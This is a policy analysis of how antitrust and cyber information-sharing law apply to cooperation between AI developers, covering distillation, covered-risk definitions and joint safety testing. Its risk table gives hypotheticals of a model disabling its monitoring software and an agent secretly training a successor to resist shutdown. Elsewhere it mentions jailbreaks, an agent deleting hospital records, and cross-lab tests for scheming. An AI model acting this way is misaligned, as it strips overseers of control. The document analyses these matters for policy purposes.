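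A jailbreak prompt gets a model to ignore its safeguards. The law counts "a method of defeating a security control" as an indicator, and it defines a security control as something that protects a computer system or its information. If a prompt makes an AI assistant reveal another user's emails, it defeats such a control and is an indicator. If a second prompt makes a chatbot explain how to culture a virus, the safeguard that failed was protecting the public, and nobody has stolen or damaged any data. A developer could argue that the second prompt harmed the "integrity" of the system by making it do something forbidden. The law does not define that word, but in computer security it normally means that nobody has improperly altered or destroyed information. A cautious lawyer might therefore approve sharing the first prompt but not the second, though the second might be much more dangerous.

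Distillation is harder to classify. According to Just Security, the think tank CNAS has suggested that companies trying to stop it could share account details, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts (coded fingerprints of what users typed). The case for protecting information about the Chinese campaign against Anthropic is that the labs got in by deception and were trying to copy something the company keeps secret. The case against is that each account used the service for its intended purpose, asking questions and receiving answers, and the campaign neither disrupted the model nor took its weights.

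The exclusion for terms of service does not settle whether distillation is a cybersecurity threat. The Senate committee explained that an action can violate a consumer agreement and still be a threat, because then it is not "solely" a violation. But the committee also wanted to leave out authorized activities that happen to cause trouble, such as very heavy use of bandwidth. A distiller who used stolen passwords would clearly be a threat, but it is less clear whether one who opened accounts under false names and paid for them would be.

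Practitioners disagree about whether the 2015 law's definitions cover AI risks. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share information about attacks, told Roll Call in *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI needs. He still wanted Congress to add definitions for things like distillation. Just Security says the law does not cover the current AI risks. The developers' lawyers seem to have been at least as cautious, since the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter distillation.

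Most dangerous-capability test results fall outside the 2015 law. Suppose a developer finds that its model helps novices complete 14 of the 20 steps needed to culture a virus. That finding might be the most useful thing it could share with competitors, but it doesn't describe an attack on a computer. If the model finds an unknown flaw in a web browser during a test, the developer can share the flaw because it is a security vulnerability, but would have a weaker case for sharing the model's overall score at finding flaws.

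The 2015 law's definition of a threat does not require the attacker to be human, so Hugging Face could have relied on the law to share the methods OpenAI's agents used to attack it. Hugging Face could less easily have used the law to warn that another model, which had not attacked anyone, might be capable of the same thing.

The 2015 law doesn't protect a model's release date, because the date doesn't describe a threat and section 108(e) excludes future competitive planning. The law and the AI bill differ most on this example. If a model could help criminals write cyber weapons, its release date would relate to a risk the bill covers, and the bill's shorter list of exclusions doesn't mention release dates.

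The 2015 law generally covers attacks on AI systems much better than it covers dangers from them. In November 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that threats specific to AI are difficult to report because the law predates generative AI, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Developers who want to discuss biological weapons or loss of control do need different wording, but that doesn't mean it must be as broad as "information relating to" a risk. Congress could write a list for AI, with items such as methods of defeating safeguards, results of specified tests and descriptions of incidents.

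### How the law has worked

GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) concluded that actions under the law had "positively contributed" to sharing between the federal government and others. The main federal channel is the Automated Indicator Sharing Program, which sends indicators directly from one organization's computers to another's. According to the Congressional Research Service, the program mostly distributes indicators from government agencies, although companies can contribute their own. The Service also reports that recent inspector-general reviews have not found that anyone shared personal information in violation of the law.

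This is encouraging but only partly relevant, because the AI bill concerns exchanges between competitors, which do not have to pass through a government system. The 2015 law does not require companies to report such exchanges, so there is little public evidence of how many they make or whether the antitrust exemption encouraged them.

No court appears to have decided an antitrust case about the exemption. A simple explanation is that customers have had little to complain about, since mortgages don't get more expensive when two banks exchange the address of an attacker's server, though perhaps the law is so clear that nobody has tried to challenge it. Judges have therefore not had to decide what "boycotting" or "future competitive planning" means in this law, and the AI bill would adopt the term "boycotting" without guidance from earlier cases.

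Congress also cannot learn from the law's history how the delay track would work, because the 2015 exemption has never covered an agreement to withhold a product. Just Security presents the AI bill as taking a similar approach to the 2015 law, which is fair for much of the information track but not for the delay track. Customers lose something when AI companies agree to release a model six months later, unlike when banks share warnings, so a decade without antitrust trouble over warnings is not evidence that companies could be trusted with delays.

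Recent lapses in the law offered a rough test of how much companies depend on it. The law originally expired on 30 September 2025. Its protections lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* explained that the February renewal applied retroactively to the original expiry date. Companies deciding whether to share in October could not have known that the law would be renewed retroactively.

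Accounts of what companies did during the lapses differ. Daniel told Roll Call in October 2026 that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term law, though the uncertainty had possibly discouraged new organizations from starting. *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (Alger, 2026) quotes Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs as saying that some organizations paused sharing entirely in 2025. Both could be right if established groups kept sharing and more nervous companies stopped. The lapses removed every protection at once, including those against privacy suits and public disclosure, so they cannot show how much the antitrust exemption mattered by itself.

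As of early December 2026, a stopgap funding bill keeps the law in force until 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Industry groups want Congress to use the annual defence bill to extend it through 2035. Senator Rand Paul (R-KY), who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law, has refused to support a long renewal unless it also stops federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. His objection does not concern antitrust. If the law lapses again, its protections will cover only warnings that companies shared before the lapse.

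A lapse of the 2015 law could also create slight doubt about two definitions that the Collaboration Act borrows from it. A court would probably keep using them, but the sponsors could remove the doubt by copying the definitions into their bill.

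## How broadly should the law define AI safety?

The Collaboration Act lists six covered risks without defining AI safety, and agreements about any other danger remain subject to ordinary antitrust law. The list opens with the words "the potential for artificial intelligence", so a danger can qualify before it harms anyone, and the bill sets no minimum probability. The U.S. Senate text limits the covered risks mostly through words like "significant" and "substantially", which it leaves judges to interpret.

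### The six covered risks

| Risk | Limiting words | Inside | Outside | Doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, misuse or development by a covered nation | "Significant threat to the national security" | Chinese military hackers steal a model that can break into power stations | A Canadian company distils a model to answer its customers' emails | A private Chinese lab distils a model that is good at programming |
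| Weapons | "Substantially facilitate" | A model gives a novice working instructions for culturing a dangerous virus | A model helps someone build a pipe bomb | A model finds software flaws that owners could repair or criminals could exploit |
| Critical infrastructure | "Reasonably likely" to have a "significant impact" on security, public health or safety | An AI agent shuts off a large city's water | An AI error takes down a clothes shop's website | An AI error stops card payments nationwide for an afternoon |
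| Loss of oversight | "Substantially reduce" the ability of someone with authority over the AI | A model disables the software that monitors it | A developer won't let a journalist inspect its model | A developer publishes a model's weights and can no longer switch it off |
| Self-improvement | "Substantial risk" of a harm listed above | An agent secretly trains its successor to resist being shut down | A spam filter retrains itself every night | A model doubles the speed of its developer's research while staff approve each step |
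| Unauthorised access | "Substantial risk" of a harm listed above, or any benefit to a covered nation | Criminals copy a model that can design nerve agents | A teenager uses a parent's account for homework | An Iranian official borrows an account to correct a letter |

The covered nations are China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A company counts only if one of them owns, controls or directs it, which could be hard to prove in the case the sponsors care about most. According to Just Security, the White House science official Michael Kratsios has said Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. Moonshot is a private company. American developers could argue that the Chinese government can direct any company in the country, but a court might want evidence that it directed this one.

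The covered-nation clause also includes AI that one of these countries "trained" or "developed" itself, so a dangerous model that China's army built without stealing anything would be a covered risk. OpenAI and Google might then describe pooling their research to stay ahead of China as "assistance" in protecting against that risk. A judge would probably be sceptical, but the companies would have some support in the text.

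The weapons clause leaves out guns and ordinary explosives, however many people they kill. It includes an "offensive cyber weapon" but doesn't define the term. This could make the clause very broad, because a model that is good at programming is usually also good at finding security flaws. Developers could probably cite cyberattacks to justify delaying almost any new frontier model.

The bill doesn't define critical infrastructure either. Latta's June amendment covered disruptions with a significant impact on "national economic security", a phrase from the usual federal definition of critical infrastructure, which dates from 2001. The July bill omits that phrase. A serious enough failure of card payments would almost certainly have qualified under the June text. Under the July text, companies would have to show that the failure endangered health or safety, perhaps because people couldn't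 buy medicine, or that the word "security" alone includes economic security. A court that compared the two versions would have good reason to reject the second argument. The edit removes a tempting excuse for developers to jointly hold back a cheap payments agent on the ground that it might disturb the banks.

The oversight clause doesn't require harm, so it may cover even a recipe chatbot that stops obeying its developer. The clause could also cover the publication of model weights, because a developer can't restrict or disable copies that strangers have downloaded. Companies that sell access to closed models might therefore claim the exemption for an agreement not to publish weights, which would also spare them from competing with free copies. An opponent could reply that the developer's decision to publish, not the AI, reduces the developer's control. The clause's mention of deceptive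 and malicious activity supports this reply, but the clause lists these only as examples.

The sponsors probably narrowed the self-improvement clause by changing a "reasonable risk" of further harm to a "substantial risk". A 2% chance that a model will escape its developer's control might be reasonable to worry about without being substantial, although a court might accept a lower probability for a worse disaster. But the sponsors also widened the clause. In the U.S. House of Representatives amendment, self-improvement had to pose a risk involving weapons, infrastructure or oversight. Under the July bill, it can also qualify by creating a substantial risk that a covered nation will steal or misuse the AI.

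These cross-references can bring remote dangers within the definition. Unauthorised access qualifies if it creates a substantial risk of dangerous self-improvement, and self-improvement qualifies if it creates a substantial risk of, say, lost oversight. If "substantial" means a one in five chance, the chance that a break-in leads to lost oversight by this route could be as low as one in 25.

The clause on unauthorised access sets no threshold of seriousness for covered nations. Read literally, it includes the Iranian official's letter, because the access benefits Iran. A judge might call that absurd and require something more serious. But the covered-nation clause expressly requires a "significant threat" and the unauthorised-access clause doesn't, so companies could argue that Congress intended the difference.

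### Is distillation a safety problem?

A company that sells access to a closed model can filter dangerous requests and shut down a criminal's account. If a rival distils the model and publishes the copy's weights, anyone can use many of the same abilities without those filters. Just Security adds that users can cheaply remove any refusals that the rival trains into the copy.

Distillation also gives defenders less time. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation had helped cut that lead to 4 to 6 months. That could leave banks and hospitals with about ten fewer months to fix the flaws a new model can find. The UK's AI Security Institute measured a smaller change in cyber abilities. Open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind closed ones in 2025 and 4 to 7 months behind in mid-2026. Neither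 estimate separates the effect of distillation from that of the trailing developers' own research.

But a lead is also worth a lot of money. In a statement republished by Capitol Releases, Senator Jim Banks said the bill would protect America's "technological edge" and help keep "our competitive edge". His office complained that distillers replicate advanced models "at a fraction of the cost". Customers might consider that an advantage, since a company that spends less to copy a model can charge less for it.

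Protection against distillation therefore serves both safety and commerce, and the balance depends on what the copy can do. If a Chinese state lab copies a model's skill at designing viruses, the danger matters much more than the lost sales. If it copies the model's skill at writing advertisements, there is little danger and the American developer mostly loses customers. The bill treats both as covered risks, because its definition of unauthorised access expressly includes systematic querying to distil a model, and any benefit to a covered nation is enough. The bill would not cover copying of the same advertising skill by an American start-up, though the start-up might take just as many customers.

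In July the sponsors added "distilled" to the covered-nation clause and moved the clause from fifth place to first. Adding the word made little legal difference, because the June amendment already covered distillation for a covered nation's benefit under unauthorised access. But it brought the text closer to the sponsors' publicity about distillation.

Congress could limit this part of the exemption to safety by covering distillation only when it creates a substantial risk of one of the other listed harms. The bill already applies that test to unauthorised access by anyone outside the covered nations. But a developer may notice a campaign of suspicious questions before it knows which abilities the distiller wants. This is a good reason to let developers warn each other about any large campaign, but a weaker reason to let them withhold products.

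Some proposed responses involve withholding products. Just Security describes forthcoming work by Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, on whether American companies could rebuild part of their lead by releasing models first to trusted partners only. The companies would need to act together, because a Chinese lab could distil any comparable model it could access. American customers outside the trusted group would also have to wait, and developers would face less pressure to compete for their business. These drawbacks might be acceptable if the models could carry out serious cyberattacks, but they would be hard to justify if the models were merely better at office work.

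### How other laws define the danger

California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish safety plans, has a much more exact definition. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to either of two results in a single incident:

- death or serious injury to more than 50 people
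- more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it

The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. The law excludes information that people can already get elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. The Collaboration Act has no such exclusions, though a court might decide that a model doesn't "substantially" help a terrorist by repeating information from a library book.

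An earlier version of California's law required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act went through a similar change. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that New York also ended up with a threshold of 50 people or $1 billion and added loss of control late in drafting. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that an earlier version of RAISE required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Because few of the disasters that people worry about are probable, that requirement would have excluded most of them.

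The final RAISE Act, which AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* says New York will enforce from 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law. One difference, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, is that New York's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model evading control only if it does so in a way "that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". This is close to circular, because the definition uses the term it is defining.

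CSIS reports that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers a broader range of risks, including dangers to society such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. The EU's definition of a serious incident also includes the death of or serious harm to one person, and serious harm to the environment.

At the other extreme, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), would require outside testing of powerful models in only four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. He wants the government to be able to block a dangerous model but says this power "must be scoped" to those four areas, with protection against favouritism. The same caution makes sense when the law gives power to companies, because they can exploit their customers and don't answer to voters.

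| Source | Dangers covered | How serious must they be? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Weapons, crimes and cyberattacks without human oversight, loss of control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property loss |
| RAISE Act | Nearly the same as SB 53 | The same figures |
| EU code | Similar dangers, plus manipulation and violations of rights | No comparable number |
| Amodei's proposal | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, research that accelerates them | "Unacceptable" risk |
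| Collaboration Act | Six covered risks, including distillation by a covered nation | Words such as "significant" and "substantially" |

A numerical threshold can make a definition clearer but still be hard to apply. If an AI agent ran a telephone scam by itself and took $30,000 from each of 40,000 people, the total would be $1.2 billion. SB 53 includes theft by false pretence, but the developer could argue that these were 40,000 incidents instead of one. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft in the US House, dropped the requirement of a "single incident". That change would make it easier to add up small losses.

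A minimum number of potential deaths is also a poor test for whether engineers may exchange a warning. An engineer who finds a new way around a model's safeguards seldom knows whether it could kill 5 people or 500, and asking a competitor is partly a way to find out. A threshold makes more sense for an agreement to withhold a product, because customers immediately go without it and the companies have time to estimate the danger.

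Developers usually benefit from a narrow definition of AI safety in SB 53 and RAISE, which impose duties on them, but they benefit from a broad one in an antitrust exemption. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of AI companies seeking more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time. Congress could use these opposing incentives by writing one definition for both the duties and the exemption. A company that wanted to add a danger to the exemption would then also have to test for it and report it.

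### Child safety, fraud and mental health

The six covered risks leave out much of the harm that AI products do to ordinary people. They don't include a chatbot encouraging a teenager to stop eating, a model generating sexual images of children, or a model used to clone a man's voice and steal his mother's savings. Cooperation between companies could help with some of these harms. If OpenAI bans a user for trying to generate abusive images, he can then open an account with Google, but a warning from OpenAI might help Google stop him.

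Congress may also fail to predict the next serious danger. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear exactly how AI's risks would appear, and that a law written then could have missed the most important ones. A list of dangers drafted in 2023 might well have included biological weapons but left out industrial-scale distillation. Supporters of a broad definition can reasonably argue that lawmakers in 2026 are no better able to predict the dangers of 2029.

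Developers could use any harm the law covers to justify an agreement that restricts competition. If child safety were covered, they could agree to end free accounts, since a payment card helps show that a user is an adult. This would keep some children away from harmful chatbots, but other free users would have to start paying. If fraud were covered, developers could agree to require a $5,000 identity check for every business customer, which would deter some criminals but also many start-ups.

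The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), an anonymous survey of antitrust experts, contains two versions of this objection. One contributor pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another warned that accepting one reason unrelated to competition could open the door to "myriad other such factors". The second contributor was discussing how agencies and courts weigh evidence, but Congress would have a similar problem. If it exempted agreements about children's safety, it would find it harder to justify excluding agreements about fraud.

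Leaving a harm off the list does not make cooperation against it illegal. Google and OpenAI could still exchange a warning about a child abuser, and would have a strong defence under the rule of reason if they did not share prices or product plans. The main drawbacks of a narrow list are delay and worry, because the companies' lawyers would have to think about each case. Some lawyers might also treat the omission as a sign that Congress disapproved of such cooperation.

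Customers often reward a company for protecting them but seldom for protecting strangers, so developers have a better case for acting together against a biological attack than against harm to their own users. Fraud can also harm strangers, since a person deceived by a cloned voice may never have used the product that made it. Fraud is therefore one of the stronger candidates for inclusion among the harms the bill omits, at least for warnings.

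The bill uses the same list of six risks for exchanging information and for agreeing to delay. Congress could instead use two lists, letting developers warn each other about fraud and child abuse as well as the six risks, but allowing joint delays only for dangers that could kill many people or do comparable damage. As with the bakers' exemption, a broad list does much less harm when it covers only warnings, as long as the exclusions for prices and plans are strong.

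### Three ways to write the definition

Congress can write a closed list, set a general standard, or write a list that an agency may extend. The differences would matter most when a new danger appeared. In 2028, for example, developers might discover that their latest models can guide a novice through building a drone that hunts down a particular person. If the drone carried an ordinary explosive, none of the bill's six risks would clearly cover it.

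With a closed list, the developers would get no exemption until Congress amended the law. Congress took 20 months to turn the 2014 statement on cyberattacks into a statute, and a model can go through several generations in that time. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that promotes independent testing of AI, endorsed a separate AI bill in another statement carried by Capitol Releases, saying that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". But a closed list lets engineers find out relatively quickly whether something is covered, and anyone who wants a wider exemption has to argue for it in public.

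Even a closed list can be vague if its terms are undefined. The bill doesn't define "offensive cyber weapon" or "significant threat", so judges would have to decide much of what those terms cover. An early version of New York's RAISE had a different problem because it singled out distilled models. CSIS points out that the law would have missed any small models that developers made powerful in other ways. Legislators eventually removed the reference. An exemption should, where possible, name the dangerous ability and not just the technique that currently produces it.

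A general standard might exempt cooperation against any "serious risk to public safety". It would cover the drone immediately, along with cars, medicines and perhaps social media. Stevens refused to make that kind of open-ended exception in the engineers' case. Such a vague standard would give customers little protection. It would also give engineers and their companies little certainty, because the companies might have to wait years for a court to decide whether their risk was serious enough, and pay treble damages if they had guessed wrong.

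An agency that could extend the list might add the drone within weeks. Existing laws offer only partial precedents for such a power. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend yearly updates to the definitions of frontier models and their developers, but not to the list of catastrophic dangers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Great American AI Act would require yearly recommendations on key definitions from 2028 and let the Secretary of Commerce write rules to carry out its provisions. The EU's AI Office can go further and apply its strictest rules to a model that falls below the usual threshold of computing power. California considered giving its attorney general a role in extending coverage to smaller developers, but the change would have required new legislation to take effect, and the state dropped the idea.

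Delegation would move some of the lobbying from Congress to the agency. Developers could press it to add a harm that would justify a profitable agreement, and a president could press it to add one that was politically useful. The Chamber's contributors disagreed about how much to trust the agencies. One thought that agency guidance would be easier to correct than a statute and less directly political, while another wished for more confidence in the people now running the agencies. Both were discussing guidance on existing law. An agency that could enlarge an exemption would have much more power than one that only explained its enforcement plans.

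Congress could limit that power by requiring the agency to publish its evidence and show that a new danger was as serious as those on the list. Each addition could expire after a year unless Congress adopted it. Congress could also confine additions to the information track. The developers in the drone example could then warn each other within weeks and compare ways of blocking the instructions, but Congress would have to pass a new law to exempt any agreement to hold back their models.

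## Which information exchanges and joint evaluations can safely be covered?

An exemption can safely let AI developers exchange jailbreaks, incident reports, test methods, and test results for released models. Sharing results for unreleased models is riskier, and sharing launch dates is riskier still, because rivals who know each other's plans can compete less aggressively without agreeing to anything.

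### How an exchange of facts helps rivals

Suppose two box makers sell to factories at privately negotiated prices. Either can win a customer by offering 5% off. But if they tell each other their quotes, the competitor can match the discount the same day, and the firm that offered it gains nothing. Both soon stop offering discounts, even though they never agreed to.

The Supreme Court considered a similar practice in *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969). Eighteen companies shipped about 90% of the cardboard boxes made in the southeastern United States. When a competitor asked, each company revealed the latest price it had charged or quoted to a particular customer, and expected the same in return. The companies had not agreed to keep to any price, and prices had been falling. The Court still found a violation because the exchange tended to stop prices from falling further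 in a market where a few sellers dominated, the boxes were much alike, and customers chose mainly on price.

In *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978), makers of plasterboard had phoned each other to check discounts that customers said rivals had offered. They argued that they needed the calls to comply with a different statute, which restricted charging customers different prices but let a seller match a rival's offer. The Court rejected this defense, so a respectable reason for exchanging prices is not enough. It also said that exchanges of information are not illegal per se, since some make markets more competitive. Judges must consider the industry's structure and the nature of the information, and current prices are the most dangerous kind.

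*Todd v. Exxon* (2001) shows that an intermediary doesn't necessarily make an exchange safe. An employee alleged that 14 oil companies, with 80 to 90% of the industry's workforce, had used surveys to compare what they paid managers and technical staff. A consultant combined the figures before distributing them, but some averages covered as few as three companies. The surveys also included future salary budgets, and employees could not see the results. A federal appeals court let the case go ahead.

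The Justice Department applied similar ideas to software in its case against RealPage, whose program recommended rents to competing landlords using private data from their leases. Under the settlement the department proposed in November 2025, RealPage could train its models on private lease data only if the data was at least 12 months old, and could not use competitors' private data when recommending a rent. These terms were negotiated, so they do not establish that year-old data is always safe.

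These cases suggest five features that make an exchange more or less dangerous:

- **Age:** last year's price helps a rival much less than next month's.
- **Detail:** a quote to a named customer is easier to match than a general trend.
- **Aggregation:** an average hides what each company did, if enough companies contribute.
- **Recipients:** customers can use published figures to shop around, but cannot use figures that only sellers see.
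- **Closeness to price or plans:** competitively sensitive information, such as prices, costs, customers, release dates and product plans, helps rivals to coordinate directly.

All of this matters more in the AI industry because only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and each therefore has few rivals to watch.

### Six things developers might exchange

| Information | What makes it safer | What makes it riskier | Should an exemption cover it? |
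|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report | It describes a failure | It may name customers or reveal costs | Yes, without those details |
| Jailbreak | It has little to do with price or plans | Very little | Yes |
| Evaluation method | Anyone can use it | It may hint at a product in development | Yes |
| Result on a released model | Rivals can already buy access to the model | Developers may agree on how to advertise it | Yes |
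| Result on an unreleased model | Outsiders can check for danger before release | It is new, private and close to product plans | Only with safeguards |
| Launch date | A few people may need it to prepare defences | It is a future plan | Rarely |

Jailbreaks show why Congress shouldn't judge an exchange only by how old and how detailed the information is. Sharing a jailbreak helps other developers most on the day someone discovers it, and they need the exact prompt. A rule that made developers wait three months or describe the prompt in general terms would defeat the purpose of sharing it. The exchange is still safe for competition, because a prompt that gets a model to explain nerve agents doesn't reveal what a developer will charge for a subscription.

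Incident reports should be edited before they are shared to remove customers' names and financial details. If an AI agent deletes a hospital's records, other developers need to know what instructions the agent had, which permission it misused and why nobody stopped it, but not which hospital it was or that the hospital received a $2 million refund.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thinks developers are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns by testing each other's models and sharing incident reports, even without an exemption. But he warns that safety work could lead developers to specialise, with one serving businesses and another consumers. Dividing up customers is market allocation, unlike dividing up a list of tests, which developers can do safely.

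Companies occasionally have a safety reason to share launch dates. Suppose Anthropic finds that an unreleased model can exploit a flaw in Google's Chrome browser. Google has to repair the flaw before the release, so Anthropic may need to tell Google how many weeks remain. Google's browser engineers would then know a competitor's launch timing, which Google's AI executives would want to know too. An exemption could cover that message if it stayed with the engineers, but there is no similar reason to exchange a calendar of next year's releases.

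### Advance notice of what a rival's model can do

Advance notice can expose dangers in models that are already on sale. Suppose OpenAI discovers that an unfinished model can help with a step in making a pathogen, and that nobody had thought to test models on that step. If OpenAI tells Google and Anthropic, they can check their own models, including those already on sale, and add safeguards before a criminal discovers the same thing.

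Google and Anthropic would also learn roughly how good OpenAI's next model is, and perhaps when to expect it. Felstead notes that access to an unreleased model may let a competitor infer market-sensitive information even if nobody mentions prices or dates. If Google learned that OpenAI's release was still four months away, it might put off a price cut planned for next week, which would hurt customers. If it learned that OpenAI was ahead, it might release its own model sooner, with less testing, which would hurt safety.

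OpenAI could reduce both problems by sharing the test instead of its score. A message such as "Check whether your models can do this step" would still be a useful warning without saying which model prompted it, when that model will be ready or how well it writes software. The recipients could probably guess some of this, since few companies could have sent the message, but a guess would be less useful than a release schedule for planning prices.

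Publishing a result usually makes sharing it safer, because customers get it too, but a public statement can still be a message to rivals. According to Stan, the September lawsuit over an alleged slowdown pact names Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, and the complaint relies on their public statements. A chief executive who says their company would slow down if others did might be informing the public, inviting rivals to agree, or both.

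### What developers already share

The main channel for safety information is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026):

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data
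- threats, such as people trying to gain unauthorised access to a model
- "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and the ability to act autonomously

The agreement also lets recipients use the information only for safety and security, for nine purposes that include detecting threats, evaluating models and improving safeguards. The Collaboration Act would require similar internal controls, but the Forum also limits the subject of each exchange fairly tightly. The third category still requires care, because a dangerous capability may belong to a model that nobody outside the company knows about.

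Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. They have also used the arrangement to develop guidance and test data for prompts about biology and computer security that could have good or bad uses. The Forum says the exchanges have led to concrete improvements, but Felstead found very few public details of how the arrangement works, so outsiders cannot easily check this claim.

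Some of the safest exchanges therefore already happen without an exemption. But Forum members have avoided discussing how to counter distillation, and the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that they had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify it, according to Just Security. Identifying a distiller mostly requires comparing accounts and patterns of use, while countering one may require joint decisions about whom to serve, so the members' lawyers had some reason to consider that discussion riskier.

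*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) asks for clear guidance on what security information companies can share under antitrust and export control law, and says guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. It does not ask for an exemption, but this is weak evidence that Meserole doesn't want one, because the Forum has a policy against lobbying.

In September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company did not need an antitrust waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety, and cited airlines as a precedent, according to a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal. The comparison works well for incident reports, since an airline can describe a faulty sensor without revealing its future fares. It works less well for unreleased models, because information about a model's possible dangers is also information about the company's next product.

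Sharing information only among members can also disadvantage companies outside the group. SpaceXAI and smaller developers do not belong to the Forum, so they may have to discover on their own a jailbreak that six competitors have already fixed. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers. Congress could encourage this by requiring companies that use an exemption to offer urgent warnings to any developer able to keep them secure, though each new recipient would increase the risk of a leak.

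### The 2025 cross-evaluation

In summer 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's released models, and they published the results in August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public API, which lets other programs use its models, and compared them with four OpenAI models. Both companies relaxed some of the external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

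| OpenAI's test | Main finding |
|---|---|
| Following the developer's instructions when a user tries to override them | The Claude models generally did well, slightly better than OpenAI's o3 on direct conflicts |
| Resisting jailbreaks | The Claude models did less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini |
| Avoiding invented facts | The Claude models refused up to 70% of questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused fewer but invented more |
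| Scheming, such as deceiving people to pursue a hidden aim | o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates overall |

Anthropic tested OpenAI's models and found none that seemed seriously misaligned, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). OpenAI's o3 behaved best, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

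OpenAI warned against treating the results as exact comparisons. In one test, it gave Claude prompts that people had found to work against particular OpenAI models, but Claude may have had different weaknesses. The exercise was probably most useful because it tested each company's models on questions that company had not written. Anthropic's tests included unusual subjects such as whistleblowing, which OpenAI said helped to check its models in less conventional situations.

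The evaluation also carried about as little antitrust risk as a joint test can, because each company tested products that anyone could use and customers could read the results. The disadvantage was that a test of released models can find a danger only after customers, and perhaps criminals, have had access to them. OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 when it published the findings on its older models.

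OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a second round of testing each other's models in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. A summary on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, describes a proposed binding agreement under which each company would test the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones, and neither would keep the other's data. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, reports that the companies reached the contract stage and then dropped the deal for unknown reasons.

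Antitrust may have played a part, but limiting the tests to released models would have removed much of the risk. Ehsan suggests other obstacles, which an antitrust exemption would not remove. A tester could use a model's answers to distil it, and a company that released a model after a rival's written warning might face worse lawsuits if something went wrong.

### The law on joint research

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives partial protection to some joint safety work. Congress passed it in 1984 to encourage competitors to do research together, and extended it to joint production in 1993. Courts must judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason, even if the conduct would otherwise be illegal per se. If the participants notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission in time, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual damages,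 not treble damages. Participants who win can sometimes recover their legal fees.

The Act covers experiments, theoretical analysis, prototype testing, and the collection and exchange of research information. Felstead concludes that the Act would probably protect developers who design and run a joint test for dangerous behaviour, or exchange benchmarks for measuring it.

The Act does not cover agreements to divide up markets, or exchanges of information between participants about prices, costs, sales or marketing that the venture does not reasonably require. It also excludes agreements that restrict how a participant markets, distributes or provides its products, apart from some arrangements for what the venture itself produces. Delaying deployment restricts the provision of a product, so an agreement to do so is excluded. A coordinated pause has a further problem, because the Act generally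 excludes agreements that limit participants' other research, except to protect confidential information.

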